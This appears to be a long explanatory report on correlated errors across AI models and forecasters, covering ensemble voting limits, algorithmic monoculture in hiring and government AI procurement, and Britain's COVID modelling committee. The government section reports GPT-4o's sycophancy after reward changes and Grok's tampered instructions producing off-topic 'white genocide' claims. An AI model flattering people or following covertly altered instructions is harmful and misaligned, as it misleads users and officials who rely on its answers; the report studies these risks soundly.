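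Companies may also train models on text that other companies' models wrote. Goel and colleagues showed that this kind of training can pass knowledge from one model to another. They trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, then tested them on questions that only the weak model would have been expected to get right. The trained models answered 42 percent of these correctly. Mistakes could presumably spread the same way, but evidence of how often this happens between companies is missing. The near-identical models from Google and Writer may be an example of this, but they could equally have a common base model.

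Search results are a fourth possible cause. They can't explain Spiro's result, because those models had no access to search, but they could matter in live forecasting, where two models that read the same mistaken article may both repeat its error. Aitchison and colleagues gave their models news to read, and the strongest unmodified ones made tightly correlated forecasts, but the test did not separate the effect of the news from the effect of training.

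The format of a test can also account for some of the similarity in models' mistakes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shuffled the answer options and found that the largest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. Nearly all of this pattern came from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain much of the similarity among large models' mistakes.

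Of these causes, tuning has the strongest experimental support, but that evidence covers only repeated answers from one model. Shared web text more likely explains why models from different companies make the same mistakes. A good test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their mistakes, but none of these studies did this.

### Why gains level off as models are added

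With an average correlation of 0.39, a panel of models like Kohli's could not equal more than about 2.6 independent votes, however many models it included. The first five models were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added 0.22. The best single model matched or beat the panel. On one of the three datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for the majority vote of all nine models.

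Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much error remains however many models vote. They assume that each model's success on a question depends partly on a factor that affects all the models and partly on luck of its own. With enough models, the individual luck averages out. The majority is then wrong whenever the shared factor is bad enough to make more than half the models fail. If each model has accuracy a and ρ is the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err, the share of questions that even the best voting rule gets wrong is

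Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution, or bell curve. For models that are each right 75 percent of the time, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Error with unlimited models |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 10.9% |
| 0.55 | 18.2% |
| 0.8 | 22.5% |

The average correlation (ρ) among 12 real models on medical exam questions was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.55, combining an unlimited number of models would reduce the error only from 25 to 18 percent.

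Turkmen and colleagues therefore choose models one at a time, picking the one whose answers add the most information about the truth beyond the answers they already have. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models. The best single model's error rate was also about 17 percent, so adding four models lowered it by less than a percentage point. A rule that put more weight on avoiding similar answers did worse, at about 17.3 percent, because it selected weak models.

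Combining every available model can increase errors. On a general-knowledge test, the best single model was wrong about 15 percent of the time, while a combination of all 13 was wrong 17.1 percent of the time. The combination method estimates the most likely answer for each pattern of votes. Thirteen true-or-false votes can form 8,192 patterns, but the method had only 8,000 examples to learn from. The weights economists fit to combine forecasts fail for a similar reason.

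Choosing models from different families can also disappoint when an agency wants one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their error correlation is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 25 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both models then accept 13.0 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 11.1 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 20 percent reduces it to 9.8 percent.

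Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The rate at which both models gave an accepting verdict fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

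### Attempts to make models differ

The easiest way to make the models' errors less correlated is to change their instructions. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the answers more random by different amounts lowered it to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Mixing models from two companies gave the lowest correlation, 0.40, but ten forecasters with that correlation would be worth only about 2.2 independent ones. In AI-written programs, new instructions made almost no difference to joint failures.

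In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They found that much of the measured similarity came from comparing answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. They also found that prompting reliably made the answers more varied. For forecasting, though, varied wording is useful only if the probabilities also differ.

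Training models to disagree is difficult. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models one after another, rewarding each for predicting text well and for differing from the earlier ones. On unfamiliar text, their ensembles did not do significantly better than ensembles trained without the reward for differing. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits on training predictors that are each accurate but do not fail together.

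Extra training on a particular task looks more promising. The extra-trained model in Aitchison and colleagues' best team fell outside the main cluster of models, as did Grok 4. But this is only one example of extra training, and the test does not show whether models from several companies would stay different if they all had the same extra training.

An agency can also add checks that don't rely on language models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer for regulators and senior leaders, recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges with different training histories. It also advises treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. Kohli found that even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

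## Hiring and government: many institutions using one model

An agency that pools several models still has to consider what other agencies are using, because an ensemble that everyone adopts becomes a single system they all depend on. If every hospital in a country plans its beds from the same pooled epidemic forecast, they will all run short in the same week when that forecast is too low. Whether one institution should consult several models is therefore a separate question from whether many institutions should use the same one.

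Researchers call the use of one model by many institutions an algorithmic monoculture, and they have studied it most closely in hiring. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same screening service. One reason is that few organisations have the resources to build their own.

### How two employers can both lose by sharing a better algorithm

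*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who hire from the same pool of candidates. Each employer can either have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that gives every customer the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 10, 4 and 2 to either employer. A recruiter ranks them correctly 75 percent of the time, but otherwise overlooks A's strengths and ranks them B, C, A. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 10 percent of the time. All these mistakes are independent of one another. The table shows the average value of the person each employer hires:

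| | Chance that nobody hires A | Employer 1's hire | Employer 2's hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 6.25% | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Only employer 1 uses the algorithm | 2.5% | 7.35 | 6.45 |
| Both use the algorithm | 10% | 6.60 | 6.60 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises an employer's average from 6.75 to 7.35 if the rival uses a recruiter, and from 6.45 to 6.60 if the rival uses the algorithm. Both therefore buy the algorithm and average 6.60, when they could have averaged 6.75 by both using recruiters. A single mistake in the shared ranking is enough to leave A without a job, whereas two separate recruiters would both have to overlook her. This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

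Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however good recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that two employers will both choose, even though it leaves them worse off than if both had relied on recruiters, provided two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either one is better on average than its second choice. The second is that the employer who hires second gains if the employer who hired first used a less accurate ranking. The proof also assumes that both employers value candidates in the same way, that each hires one person, that candidates accept any offer, and that recruiters' errors are independent.

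The conditions do not always hold. Suppose the typical mistake is to overrate C, and each ranking has a 25 percent chance of making it and coming out as C, A, B. C then gets a job about 44 percent of the time with separate recruiters, compared with 25 percent with one shared ranking. Sharing helps because once the first employer has hired C, the second can't repeat the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise found a case with 15 candidates in which the second employer did better by using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

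The calculated losses are also small. In one example with three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowered the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the problem. In the example with A, B and C, sharing would be better than using two recruiters if the algorithm made its mistake less than 6.25 percent of the time.

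### One vendor and 4.2 million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The games measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. On average, 42 percent of applications got no recommendation from the model, and the study counts these as rejections because employers rarely reconsider them when a position has thousands of applicants.

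Most employers had their own models, but the models had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Forty-two models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model could get the same score twice.

About 10 percent of the people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, and 4 percent of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues found that, at every number of applications, these rates were higher than they would be if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent. If every position had a rejection rate of 42 percent and the decisions were independent, only about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four and about 0.02 percent from all ten. The study's baseline is more exact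 because it uses the positions each person applied to.

However, the baseline treats all applicants to a position as equally likely to be rejected, and real applicants differ. Suppose half of them have a 20 percent chance of rejection at each position and half have a 64 percent chance. The average is still 42 percent, but about 8 percent of applicants would be rejected from all four positions, even if the employers made their decisions independently. Jo and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to separate hard questions from shared blind spots.

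Differences like these would explain less of the result for ten applications, because in this example only about 0.6 percent of people would fail everywhere. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 20 people. People who find a job may also stop applying, which would raise the share of unsuccessful people among those with ten applications.

To support the baseline, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and other economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline predicted fairly well how often an invented applicant heard from nobody. For applicants with four applications, it predicted 33 percent, and the actual figure was 29 percent. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra rejections at pymetrics come from centralised screening. But Kline's team had designed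 the applications to be equally appealing, so they varied little in the qualities that make some real people fail everywhere. The comparison therefore can't show whether separate employers would also have turned down the same real applicants.

Better evidence comes from a simulation in which the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, whether or not those people had applied for the jobs. Each of the 939 applicants with results was recommended by at least 52 models, but people don't apply to hundreds of jobs. When the simulated applicants chose only among positions that shared applicants with those they had really applied to, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent. If rejections had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

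The study also shows that an overall audit can miss discrimination in particular jobs. US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. Across all of pymetrics' positions, Black applicants were selected at about 90 percent of the White rate. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined the positions separately, the selection rate for Black applicants fell below the 80 percent threshold in about 11 percent of them, by a statistically significant margin. Responsibility is hard to assign because pymetrics built the models, but each employer chose the employees whose data trained them.

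### Repeated rejection and arbitrary answers

Models from different vendors can still fail the same people. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial models from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, three each for text, images and speech. In every setting, the three models all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one company improved its model, the gains were mostly on cases that its competitors' models already handled correctly. These results are partly due to some cases, such as blurred photographs, being hard for any model. Kim and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors when they tested language models on résumés.

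The opposite complaint is that models disagree too much. Two equally accurate models can give the same person different answers. Researchers call this model multiplicity. If two models each make the right yes-or-no decision for 90 percent of people, they can disagree about up to 20 percent of them. For those people, the result depends on which model the employer happened to buy.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), by Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt, tested both complaints on 50 language models, ranging from small open ones to leading commercial systems. Each model made predictions for six tasks with four versions of the instructions. The models were similar, but they rarely all shut out the same person. Changing the wording of the instructions produced some variety in the predictions, even with a single model.

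This is reassuring for someone who can apply to many places that use different models. It is less reassuring for someone with only two or three options, because a few models are more likely to all reject the same applicant than 50 are. When new wording in the instructions changes a model's decisions, a rejected applicant gets another chance, but a phrase that has nothing to do with the applicant can decide the outcome.

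Using one model everywhere makes treatment consistent but no less arbitrary. If a model rejects someone because of a quirk in its training, every employer that uses it will reject that person for the same reason. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, favours each employer adding some randomness to its screening. An employer could limit this to borderline cases, where the scores are a poor guide to who is better, and still treat clearly strong and clearly weak applicants consistently.

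### Which objections to monoculture hold up

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the model of the two employers, so he is partly reassessing his own earlier work.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. Employers who share a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so the second employer hires the runner-up, and so on. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

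A shared algorithm could still exclude a whole racial or religious group by ranking all its members at the bottom, and 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to all do that. But separate algorithms can exclude people in other ways. For example, an applicant whom all 90 rank second will get no offer if each ranks a different person first. Which system is worse for a group depends on how biased the algorithms are, and Hedden and Raghavan find no general answer.

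Separate algorithms do not guarantee that people take turns being unemployed, either. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its top choice, so A and C get jobs. If both rankings are reversed the next year, the employers hire A and C again, and B is still unemployed. If both employers had used the ranking A, B, C, reversing it would have given C a job and left A without one.

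This defence depends on a fixed number of places, so it doesn't apply to pymetrics' first stage, which recommended everyone above a set score. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. Their defence is also weaker for many government decisions. If several agencies use the same faulty check for fraudulent benefit claims, no agency has to pay someone just because another agency refused to. Sharing a model can then increase the number of people wrongly excluded. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

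They also consider whether a shared algorithm gives people too little control over their prospects or makes the system too easy to game. They find effects in both directions. A single test gives everyone one target, but a score that averages many tests is harder to raise without real improvement.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a monoculture wastes information. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true quality had a standard deviation of 1, and employers whose estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Separate estimates led to better hires than one shared estimate of the same accuracy. But the best hires came from a shared ensemble that averaged all the employers' estimates. With ten employers, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16, and every hiring decision uses that average instead of a single estimate.

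In practice, the advantage of separate estimates would be smaller, because recruiters share prejudices and algorithms learn from overlapping data. The ensemble would also be hard to build. Hedden and Raghavan point out that every hiring manager would have to assess every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a monoculture may stop learning. Suppose a recruitment platform ranks people by how recruiters have responded to them. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing her to anyone, and then no new responses can correct her ranking. If there were several separate platforms, they would all have to make the same mistake for her to be hidden everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a choice between two options, where everyone picks whichever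 has done better so far. Given enough time, groups that do not share their results with each other are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option than one group that shares everything.

Platforms such as Google, Netflix and LinkedIn reduce this problem by deliberately showing some lower-ranked results. The problem is also smaller in hiring, because most employers have to try someone other than the top candidate. In the hiring simulations, employers using separate rankings still learned more than those who shared one ordinary ranking. Employers who shared an ensemble learned about as much as those using separate rankings and made better hires.

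These simulations don't include outages or tampering with the algorithm. Either would harm only one employer if each used a separate system, but all of them if they shared an ensemble.

### Governments with one AI supplier

A government that gives all its departments the same general-purpose language model faces this risk on a larger scale. The model might summarise intelligence in one department, draft benefit decisions in another and forecast hospital demand in a third. Separate failures would be unlikely to coincide, but a fault at the supplier could affect all three departments on the same day. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring screening service that eight of the ten largest federal agencies used. A long outage there could disrupt recruitment at thousands of employers.

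Tampering with an AI model can spread quickly. Early on May 14, 2025, someone altered the standing instructions that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, received before answering users on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an answer about South African politics.

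The off-topic answers stopped within a few hours. Late the next day, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted the person responsible had bypassed its review process and promised more checks. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. The company has since published Grok's instructions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved.

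The altered instructions were for Grok on X, so a customer who used the underlying model with its own instructions may not have been affected. The change was also easy to notice. If someone had instead told a model to slightly lower every estimate of flood risk, departments might have relied on those estimates for months. With only one supplier, they would have had no other model's estimates to compare them with.

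Faults can also reach everyone without tampering. The blog post *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) cites an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to changes in how it rewarded the model in training, including the use of users' ratings, and admitted that it had not tested specifically for the problem before release. A government's AI adviser with that fault would tend to tell ministers what they wanted to hear.

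Language models' errors are highly correlated, but a second supplier protects against these failures better than that correlation suggests. Two companies' models may misjudge the same election, but an employee who rewrites one company's instructions does not change the other's. Most outages and bad updates also affect only one company. The protection is weaker if both companies depend on the same data centre or type of chip, and prue notes that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's hardware. A second supplier also does little against mistakes that the models share. In a scenario in the post, several governments' AI systems, trained on similar diplomatic texts, all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war.

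The post's precedent for using several suppliers is a US Department of Defense policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required that at least two plants be able to make the chips for critical military electronics. Chips from a second plant could directly replace identical chips from the first, but a second language model may behave differently, so staff would have to test it on each task and perhaps rewrite its instructions. They would have to repeat the tests whenever either supplier updated its model.

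Each new supplier also gives attackers another way in. Suppose each supplier independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious security breach every year. If three suppliers all hold the same sensitive data, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 2 percent to almost 6 percent, although the chance that all three will be breached in the same year is less than one in 100,000. Using several suppliers therefore makes a total loss of service less likely but a leak more likely. According to the post, even the leading AI companies struggle to meet governments' security needs, and smaller companies would need public money to do so.

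These costs are easier to justify for some uses than for others. The post proposes the strictest requirements for systems that influence national security, the courts or essential infrastructure. A department could use one supplier for routine drafting and wait out an outage. For work that cannot wait, it could keep a second model ready and regularly give both the same test questions, which would also help it notice when an update or a hidden instruction had changed one model's answers. But if every department bought this arrangement from the same contractor, a fault in the contractor's software could still disable both models everywhere.

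## Britain's pandemic committee: one public statement from several models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams in Britain ran their own models of the epidemic, but ministers usually received one agreed account of the results, produced by a committee called SPI-M-O. This committee was the emergency version of a standing government panel of disease modellers. It reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, briefed the prime minister. SPI-M-O combined some numbers by formula, as the American forecast hubs do with their entries, and used discussion for everything else.

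### How the committee reached a consensus

The models came from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), the universities of Warwick and Exeter, and other institutions. *A consensus of evidence* (Medley, 2022), by Graham Medley, the LSHTM professor who chaired the committee, describes how their results became one statement. Officials sent questions to the committee, and its members compared their answers and looked for faults in each other's assumptions. They looked for faults so often that "tell me why I'm wrong" became committee slang. Civil servants then wrote most of the statement for other civil servants to read.

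Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, became executive co-chair at the end of March 2020. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), she says she signed off the consensus statements before they went to SAGE. SAGE added evidence from other fields, and Vallance and Whitty took the result to ministers.

The Inquiry's report on government decision-making, Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that the consensus approach was effective on balance. Medley estimated that it added at most two days, and it meant ministers did not have to judge between competing experts. But SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that a single view gives policymakers too few options. Hallett wants future minutes to state the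 group's confidence and explain the main uncertainties.

### Combining estimates of R

The committee's best-known number was R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1. At first the teams agreed on a range for R by discussion. From about May 2020, SPI-M-O calculated the range from at least three models, and often more than ten, according to *Chapter 5*, an official UK government account of the modelling.

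The committee used meta-analysis, a standard way of pooling results from separate studies. *The Good of the Many*, from the IMA, a professional body for mathematicians, explains that the method had to be simple and well established because there was no time to peer-review a new one.

The simplest kind of meta-analysis gives more weight to estimates with narrower ranges. Suppose one model estimates R at 1.4 with a standard error of 0.02, and another estimates it at 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1. The first gets 25 times as much weight, and the combined R is 1.38. This weighting makes sense for medical trials, where a narrow range usually means more patients, but a model's range may be narrow only because the model leaves out some of the uncertainty. SPI-M-O weighted all the models equally, which would give 1.2 in this example.

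It also used a random-effects version of the method, which Maishman and colleagues (2021) set out in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*. This version allows the models to differ by more than their own stated errors would explain. If model i has a stated variance vᵢ and the extra variance between models is τ², the variance of an equally weighted average of N models is

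[Σ(vᵢ + τ²)] / N²

If 12 models, the number Maishman and colleagues describe, each have a stated standard error of 0.05, and τ is 0.1, the 90 percent range extends about 0.05 either side of the average. If the average is 1.1, the range runs from 1.05 to 1.15, and the epidemic is almost certainly growing.

This calculation treats the models' errors as unrelated. Medley writes that giving all the teams the same data was essential for reaching a consensus, but shared data also make shared errors more likely. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the range would widen to 0.96 to 1.24, so the epidemic might be shrinking.

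Maishman and colleagues point out that R has no gold standard to compare estimates with, so past estimates cannot show which range is right. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number* (2024) found that the combined R for April to December 2021 was robust to different weights and numbers of models. The combined R could still be inaccurate if the models shared an error. The study also found that checking R against several kinds of data made it more robust.

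The number of new infections is easier to check, because surveys tested random samples of people. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) gave three estimates for England on October 31:

| Source | Data up to | New infections a day |
|---|---|---|
| REACT-1 survey | October 25 | 86,300–105,800 |
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey | October 23 | 38,500–79,200 |
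| SPI-M-O consensus | October 27 | 50,000–63,000 |

The committee's range was about a third as wide as the ONS range and lay entirely below REACT-1's. The next consensus statement, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), combined six models and gave a range of 58,000 to 83,000. It also reported the latest ONS estimate, 45,700, which was below that range. The surveys had their own errors and covered slightly different dates, but these gaps suggest that the combined ranges were too narrow.

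### Report 9 and the first lockdown

On March 16, 2020, Imperial's modellers published *Report 9* (Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, 2020), which examined how measures such as school closures and social distancing could reduce deaths and demand for health care. The government introduced advisory restrictions the same day and a mandatory lockdown a week later, so people often describe *Report 9* as the model that caused the lockdown.

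Two weeks before Imperial's warning, on March 2, the modelling committee produced a paper warning of more than 500,000 deaths, according to a special report by the journalists Grey and MacAskill. On March 18, according to documents from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), SAGE advised closing schools across the country as soon as practicable, to keep intensive care from exceeding its capacity.

However, this agreement depended on few teams. Grey and MacAskill report that two modelling centres, Imperial and LSHTM, mostly drove government policy. Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that modellers from these two institutions dominated the committee and that this made its advice less robust. According to the UK government's account, larger groups could quickly move staff onto the pandemic while smaller ones could not, so early results got less checking than later ones. Hallett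 recommends a permanent register of experts, open to applications, so that a future committee can draw on more institutions from the start.

The early models also had much in common. The teams had little data beyond early figures from China and an outbreak on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship, and they adapted some of their models from ones built for influenza. If the teams had all overestimated the share of infected people who die, their forecasts of deaths would all have been too high.

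The teams had done less work on what a lockdown would achieve. John Edmunds of LSHTM told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such measures were politically acceptable. Hallett found that the government's failure to state its aims made the modelling less useful.

People outside the committee could not judge how far other teams agreed with Imperial. SAGE released a first set of papers on March 20 but no minutes until May 29. Medley notes that a member's own research is not SPI-M-O output unless a consensus statement includes it, but Report 9 was public weeks before SAGE's minutes were.

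### The briefing of October 31, 2020

On October 31, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, to begin on November 5. Before the announcement, Vallance and Whitty presented charts of the epidemic. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), Johnson said that no responsible prime minister could ignore the figures.

One chart showed how many people might die each day that winter if neither policy nor behaviour changed. It had four curves from different modelling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, rose above 4,000 deaths a day. A warning in capital letters said that these were scenarios and not predictions or forecasts.

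The BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* reported that the highest curve was weeks old and had projected 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, about four times the actual average. The local restrictions introduced that month cannot explain much of this gap, because deaths follow infections by several weeks. But critics were wrong to conclude that the advisers always exaggerated. Many people had criticised Whitty in September for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November, and the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020) shows that England and Wales reached about that level in the last week of October.

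The briefing also included a better guide, SPI-M-O's combined projections for the next six weeks, which assumed that current trends would continue. A later set of slides from the UK government (2020) summarised them as showing that hospital admissions could pass their spring peak by the end of November and that deaths would be approaching theirs by mid-December. The October slides showed hospitals exceeding even their surge capacity around December 4. This was a strong argument for acting soon that did not depend on the 4,000 figure.

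But the six-week projections contained an error. The top of the range for early December had been about 1,500 deaths a day, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*, or 1,400 according to the Jersey Evening Post. The government cut it to just under 1,000. A note on the amended slides attributes the error to a mistake in the interquartile range, which is meant to contain the middle half of possible outcomes, and says the lessons of the charts are unchanged.

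This correction did not apply to the winter scenarios, although people soon confused the two. In a House of Lords debate on November 9, the former chancellor Lord Lamont said the graph rising to 4,000 should never have been shown and asked why the government had later modified it (Hansard, 2020).

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK Statistics Authority's regulatory arm, objected to how the government had published the figures. Its *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) notes that the sources for the slides came out three days after the slides. Johnson had also referred to the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which officials use for planning, but its data and assumptions were not public. The regulator said that when ministers cite a model to justify a major decision, they should publish its results, methods and key assumptions at the same time.

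Hallett found that ministers had not understood the difference between forecasts and scenarios. The government used draft worst-case scenarios to help make its public case for the lockdown, and the press and some politicians attacked the modellers when those "predictions" did not come true. She proposes that governments have a training module on basic scientific and modelling concepts ready to give to ministers and officials at the start of the next emergency.

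### Why averaging suits forecasts better than scenarios

SPI-M-O could have averaged the four winter curves into one with a peak well below 4,000, but the result would not have been a forecast. Medley describes a range of outputs that depend increasingly on assumptions. A forecast for the next two weeks needs almost no assumptions about policy, because most people who will enter hospital are already infected. A projection for three to six weeks assumes the virus will keep spreading as it does now. Longer scenarios also need assumptions about future restrictions, behaviour and vaccines.

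Teams that forecast next week's admissions are all estimating the same number, so averaging their forecasts can cancel some of their errors. Scenarios, however, may describe different futures. Suppose one team assumes a lockdown and projects 100 deaths a day in January, while another assumes no new measures and projects 1,000. The mean, 550, matches neither scenario. If the two scenarios were equally likely, 550 would be the expected number of daily deaths, which might be useful to someone who can't influence the decision. But a minister deciding whether to impose the lockdown needs the two figures separately.

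Averaging can mislead even when the teams assume the same policy. If one model predicts a short peak of 1,000 deaths a day in December and another predicts the same peak in February, the mean curve has two peaks of about 500. A hospital that prepared for the mean would be overwhelmed if either model were right. A mean hurricane track that runs between two likely paths is misleading in the same way.

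SPI-M-O did average some scenarios. It made them comparable by giving each team the same future values of R from a set date, then combined the results of at least three models. It did not combine the more complex scenarios, in which teams relied partly on their own judgement about, for example, how well vaccines would work. Instead, it drew conclusions from the differences between runs. In early 2021, for example, it concluded that lifting restrictions would very probably cause another wave, and that nearly all older people needed to be vaccinated first. According to the UK government's account, both conclusions proved correct.

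### Would one official model have been better?

A common argument for a single official model is that it prevents officials from choosing the most convenient of several forecasts. That danger grows with the number of models. Suppose all the models are equally good and unbiased, with unrelated errors of typically 20 percent. The highest of four forecasts will be about 21 percent too high on average, and the highest of 12 about 33 percent. But adding models also makes the mean forecast more accurate, reducing its typical error from 10 percent with four models to 6 percent with 12. Journalists can also choose an extreme forecast, and many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic of the four winter curves.

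Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that if advisers gave a prime minister a range of opinions, the prime minister would just ask which one to listen to. He said the decision would then depend on one person's view.

Using one official model would not have stopped people from choosing which result to quote, however, because anyone can run a single model with several sets of assumptions and quote the worst result. Johnson also went beyond his official advisers and met dissenting scientists on September 20, 2020. It would be more effective to fix the list of models and the rule for combining them before the results are known, then publish one combined number with each model's result beside it. For scenarios, which often should not be averaged, the government could publish each model's assumptions and recent record. On October 31, that would have shown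 that the highest curve was already four times too high.

A single model is also easier to audit. Reviewers would need far longer to examine a dozen programs thoroughly, and they would also have to check the program that combines them. The faulty six-week ranges show that a published combined projection can contain errors too. But pooled models can be checked against each other, and according to the UK government's account, this comparison reduced the risk from coding errors and biases in any one model. SPI-M-O (2020) also published descriptions of the models behind its projections, with a link to the source code for Imperial's model.

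The argument that one model treats like cases alike is stronger than it may seem. Suppose four models estimate R at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 in each of two regions. The average is 1.0 in both. If the lowest model does not cover the second region, the average there rises to 1.07, and its residents could face tighter restrictions only because that model is missing. SPI-M-O's (2020) late October projections had a mild form of this problem. Each scenario used a slightly different set of models, so the curves did not quite match even for the period before the policies diverged. An institution can avoid this by comparing regions or policies using only the models that cover all of them.

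The remaining argument for an official model is that someone is accountable for it. Responsibility for the 4,000 figure was unclear. Public Health England and Cambridge produced the curve as preliminary work, Vallance and Whitty's briefing included it, and Johnson relied on the briefing. But ministers could also have used a single model to avoid responsibility. Between March 17 and April 17, 2020, they used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences. Hallett criticises the phrase for obscuring ministers' responsibility for the decisions.

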